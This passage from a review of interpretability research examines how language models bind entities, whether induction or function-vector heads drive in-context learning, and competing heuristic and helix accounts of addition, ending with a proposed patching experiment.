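Here *i*ₚ, *i*ₗ and *i*ᵣ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width *σ* depends on the position, and the other two terms each favour a single group. The table compares the formula's predictions with the output of Gemma-2-2B on one task. A score of 1 means the two probability distributions are identical.

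| Explanation | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the full formula, which averages 0.95, and the exact positional account, which averages 0.44. The exact account does worse than assigning equal probabilities because it puts all its probability on one group and scores poorly whenever the model splits its probability between neighbouring groups. Replacing the exact position with a bell curve raises the average to 0.76 without adding a mechanism, so the fair comparison is 0.95 against 0.76. The gap is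 smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where the full formula scores 0.92 to 0.94 and the bell curve alone scores 0.78 to 0.86.

The full formula has 44 adjustable numbers for a list of 20 groups, and the bell curve alone has 4, so the full formula was likely to fit somewhat better anyway. But there are good reasons to think the mixture is a real finding. The researchers scored it on combinations of positions that they had not used for fitting, and each weight had to fit every combination in which it appeared. Removing the lexical term does the most harm when the answer comes last, and removing the reflexive term does the most harm when it comes first, as the swaps had suggested. The mixture also passed a further test. When the researchers changed the second text so that the lexical or reflexive mechanism pointed to a word missing from the original, the model relied instead on an imprecise version of the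 positional mechanism.

Passing these tests would have been weak evidence if the weights could change with every prompt, the way an LSTM changed the parameters of the river models every day.

However, the formula predicts averages over 150 swaps, so it cannot show whether the model combines the mechanisms on each prompt or uses different ones on different prompts. If only the positional mechanism determined the output on half the prompts and only the lexical mechanism on the other half, the average would still show two peaks. Comparing the formula's predictions with individual outputs would help distinguish these possibilities.

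### How architecture changes the mixture

All nine models use rotary position encoding, a standard way of making attention depend on how far apart two tokens are, in every layer. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of test on 22 models, nine of which vary the encoding between layers or omit it from some. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 in every model with the same encoding in every layer and at most 0.53 in the others. It ranged from 1.85 in Qwen2.5-72B to 0.28 in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

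These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared networks of 665 million parameters that other researchers had trained with the same settings:

| Design | Ratio after training on 16,000-token texts | Ratio after further training on 32,000-token texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding in every layer | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Same, but half the layers see only nearby tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 |
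| Same again, with no encoding in the other layers | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Limiting how far some layers could attend did not reduce the ratio, but doing this and removing the encoding from the other layers roughly halved it. With both changes, a probe identified an item's place in the list with 83 per cent accuracy instead of 95, but still identified the associated object almost perfectly.

The comparison lacks a fourth network, with the encoding removed from some layers but no limit on how far any layer can attend. Without it, we cannot tell whether removing the encoding is enough on its own. SmolLM3, one of the 22 models, has roughly this design and a low ratio, but its training also differs from that of the others. Each design also had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the ratio varies by chance.

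Enouen and Galhotra predicted from the mechanisms that a model that searches by content would be good at gathering all the relevant items but worse at choosing between similar labels. At the 16,000-token stage, the network with no encoding in half its layers scored 81 per cent at returning several values stored under one label, while the standard design scored 35 per cent. When the task was to pick one label from four that shared half their words, the network scored 57 per cent and the standard design scored 85 per cent.

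These tests left out other accounts of binding. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a grid with a separate cell for each combination of entity and relation, which would matter in a passage that gives both a person's favourite food and their birthplace. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes separate slots for the current and previous entity. It also reports that newer frontier models can do a binding task that the older models it examined cannot, so the newer models may bind entities differently.

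### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Given "hot, cold; big, small; tall," a language model will probably continue with "short". It has picked up the task from the examples without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and two kinds of attention head could be responsible for it. Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding the average output of function-vector heads to the model's activations can make the model do the task even without useful examples.

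The case for induction heads came largely from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues. They found that these heads appeared during training at about the same time as the model began to use earlier text better, and that ablating them reduced this ability. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

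They scored every head for both roles. The induction score measures how strongly a head attends to the token after an earlier match in a repeated random sequence. For the function-vector score, they gave the model ten examples with shuffled answers and replaced the head's output with its average over correctly labelled examples:

$$S_{FV}(h) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; h\leftarrow \bar h\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big)$$

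Here, *p̃* is the shuffled prompt, *y* is the right answer and *h̄* is the head's average output. A high score means the head's average output helps restore the right answer.

In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were related, since the leading function-vector heads were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

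This can confound an ablation even when the two top groups share no heads. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so each top group has about 20. Ablating the top 10 per cent by induction score removes about 102 heads, which probably include many of the 20 strongest function-vector heads. A researcher would then attribute the damage to the loss of induction, when at least part of it comes from losing function-vector heads.

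Yin and Steinhardt therefore mean-ablated induction heads and function-vector heads separately, each time sparing the top 2 per cent of the other kind, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Ablating induction heads without sparing the top function-vector heads had reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. With those heads spared, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two kinds grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

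Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues came from using different measures of performance. They had compared the model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text, where a larger drop in loss means better use of context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this drop more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Induction heads therefore matter more for predicting later tokens in a long text, even though function-vector heads matter more for learning a task from a few examples.

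The second measure can also be misleading, as Olsson and colleagues noticed when ablating most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning. Suppose the loss falls from 4.0 at the 50th token to 3.5 at the 500th, an improvement of 0.5. If an ablation raises these losses to 4.5 and 3.7, the improvement becomes 0.8, although the model now predicts both tokens less well.

### What the ablations leave open

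Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads in a way that gave function-vector heads an advantage. They selected function-vector heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, then measured how removing them affected answers to other few-shot prompts. They selected induction heads by where the heads attend in random sequences, which doesn't show whether the model uses their output. Using different tasks for selection and testing prevents the scores from being tuned to particular tasks, but doesn't remove this advantage. A fairer test would also choose induction heads by their causal effect, for example on the continuation of repeated text.

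Self-repair is another possibility. If function-vector heads can compensate for missing induction heads, leaving the function-vector heads intact could hide the induction heads' contribution. Ablating matched sets of both kinds, separately and together, would reveal any interaction.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when induction heads appeared and continued to rise afterwards.

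They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. This would explain the order of events, but not the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, they suggest that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and that the heads' induction scores fall as they take on more roles. This fits poorly with the fact that ablating function-vector heads does damage even when those heads have little to do with induction. Timing alone doesn't establish either idea, since one kind of head could appear before the other without being needed for it. Preventing induction heads from forming would be a better test, though when researchers tried this, models learned other ways to copy.

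*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations on three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Each applies 36 layers. The ordinary model had 36 separate layers from the start, the grown model began with four and repeatedly copied some of them, and the looped model uses eight of its 28 layers twice. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks in all three. But ablating larger shares of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. The balance between the two mechanisms therefore depends partly on how a model gets its depth.

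In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Removing heads in order of score may therefore take out most copies of a head at once and leave few backups. The larger drop could then be due to less self-repair, rather than to induction playing a greater role in the intact model.

Another experiment suggests that the two mechanisms may sometimes be successive steps rather than alternatives. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2-2B on abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent on ABA and from 11 to 89 per cent on ABB. Ablating seven symbolic induction heads, which continue abstract patterns instead of copying particular tokens, then reduced accuracy to 65 per cent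 on ABA but left it at 89 per cent on ABB. The vector could therefore replace these heads' output completely for ABB and partly for ABA. Ablating nine later heads that retrieve the answer reduced accuracy to 13 per cent on ABA and 29 per cent on ABB. These results concern symbolic induction, so they do not show what the token-copying heads in Yin and Steinhardt's study do.

Even "function-vector head" may be too broad a category. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides these heads into writers and cancellers, and tests the groups separately and together. Ablating both groups at once shows only their net effect, which could be small even if each group has a large effect.

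### Two accounts of addition

Language models can also add small numbers without writing out any steps. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) attribute this to a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and raise the logits of answers consistent with it. One neuron might respond when the answer is between 150 and 180, and another when the second number is even. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they usually give the right answer the highest logit.

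Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models use the Clock, the angle-adding algorithm already proposed for small networks. They describe each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots\Big]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

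The matrix *C* places the helix in the model's activation space. The circle with period 10 represents a number's last digit, and the straight line represents its size.

| | Heuristics | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Llama3.1-8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J |
| Model studied in most detail | Llama3-8B | GPT-J |
| Numbers in each problem | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Operations | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | Mainly addition |
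| Main test | Ablate neurons that match a pattern | Replace activations with points on a fitted helix |

Only about 11 per cent of the pairs of numbers in the first study's range are also in the second's. This could matter, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

Nikankin and colleagues reproduced most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic with only about 200 neurons per layer, and matched 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one heuristic. A match required an overlap of at least 60 per cent between the problems that activated the neuron most and the problems that fitted the heuristic. This threshold is demanding only for narrow heuristics. For example, half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron with no preference for even numbers would already have an overlap of about 50 per cent with that heuristic.

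Their ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. For individual problems, removing neurons from several relevant heuristics did much more damage than removing the same number from irrelevant ones. The ablations show that these neurons affect the answer in the way their patterns suggest, but do not rule out an algorithm that uses them.

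Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by changing the first number in a problem and then restoring the original number's activations. Restoring the actual activations raised the original answer's logit by up to 8.34. Restoring only a helix approximation of them raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard compression of similar size. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

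They also found a helix for the sum at the last token. In GPT-J, MLP blocks 14 to 18 seem to build it, and later blocks convert it into an answer. But they could not isolate how the model combines the two numbers' helices, the step that defines the Clock. The Pizza algorithm would produce a similar representation of the sum, and so might a collection of heuristics. The evidence for the Clock is even weaker in Llama3.1-8B, where the sum's helix had less effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified algorithms, partly because of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B.

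### An experiment that could separate them

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but neither tested a case in which the two accounts predict different answers from the same network. Many of the two accounts' descriptions are compatible. For example, a neuron that responds when the sum ends in 8 would be a heuristic to Nikankin and colleagues, but adding equal waves with periods 10, 5 and 2, all peaking at 8, gives almost the same response. If the combined wave has a height of 1 at 8, its height is 0.04 at 7 and 9 and at most 0.17 at any other digit.

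Periodic representations are weak evidence for a particular algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds them in many kinds of language model. It also reports that networks trained only on addition can use several strategies when each number is a single token, and that the resulting representations depend on the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

Two other follow-ups provide useful methods. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) states both heuristics and the correct rule as candidate explanations of how models compare quantities, then tests how well each predicts the model's answers and its response to interventions. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons handle sums written as symbols, word problems and code. Neither paper compares heuristics with the Clock as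 explanations of addition.

GPT-J would be a good model for a direct test of the two accounts, using the same prompts for both and numbers from 0 to 99. The heuristic account first needs to be more specific, because a neuron that responds to sums between 150 and 180 could detect them from the two original numbers or from a record of the sum made by earlier layers. If the heuristic account is that late neurons use the original numbers, it differs from the Clock account, in which they use the sum's helix.

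The researcher would run the model on 23 + 45 and 12 + 19, whose answers are 68 and 31. Just after layer 18, they would replace the last-digit part of the first sum's helix (the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10) with the same part from the second sum's helix, leaving the rest unchanged.

| What the later layers use | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The sum's helix (Clock) | 71, the number closest to 68 that ends in 1 |
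| The original numbers (heuristics) | 68 |
| A finished answer copied by the swap | 31 |

The Clock's prediction of 71 is risky because 71 is not the answer to either problem. The researcher should repeat the swap on many pairs not used to fit the helix, and compare it with swapping a randomly chosen part of the activations that is the same size. They should also score the last digit separately, because more than 70 per cent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10. The model might therefore answer 61 even if it read the new last digit correctly.

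An answer of 71 would be evidence against heuristics that work directly from the original numbers, but not against heuristics that use the helix. It also would not show how the model built the helix. To test this, the researcher could change only the last-digit circles of 23 to those of 26 at the first number's token, then measure the sum's helix after layer 18. If the model adds angles, the last digit of the sum should move forward by three whatever the second number is. If it uses separate heuristics for different combinations, the size of the change should vary with the second number, although a large enough collection of heuristics could produce the same regular pattern.
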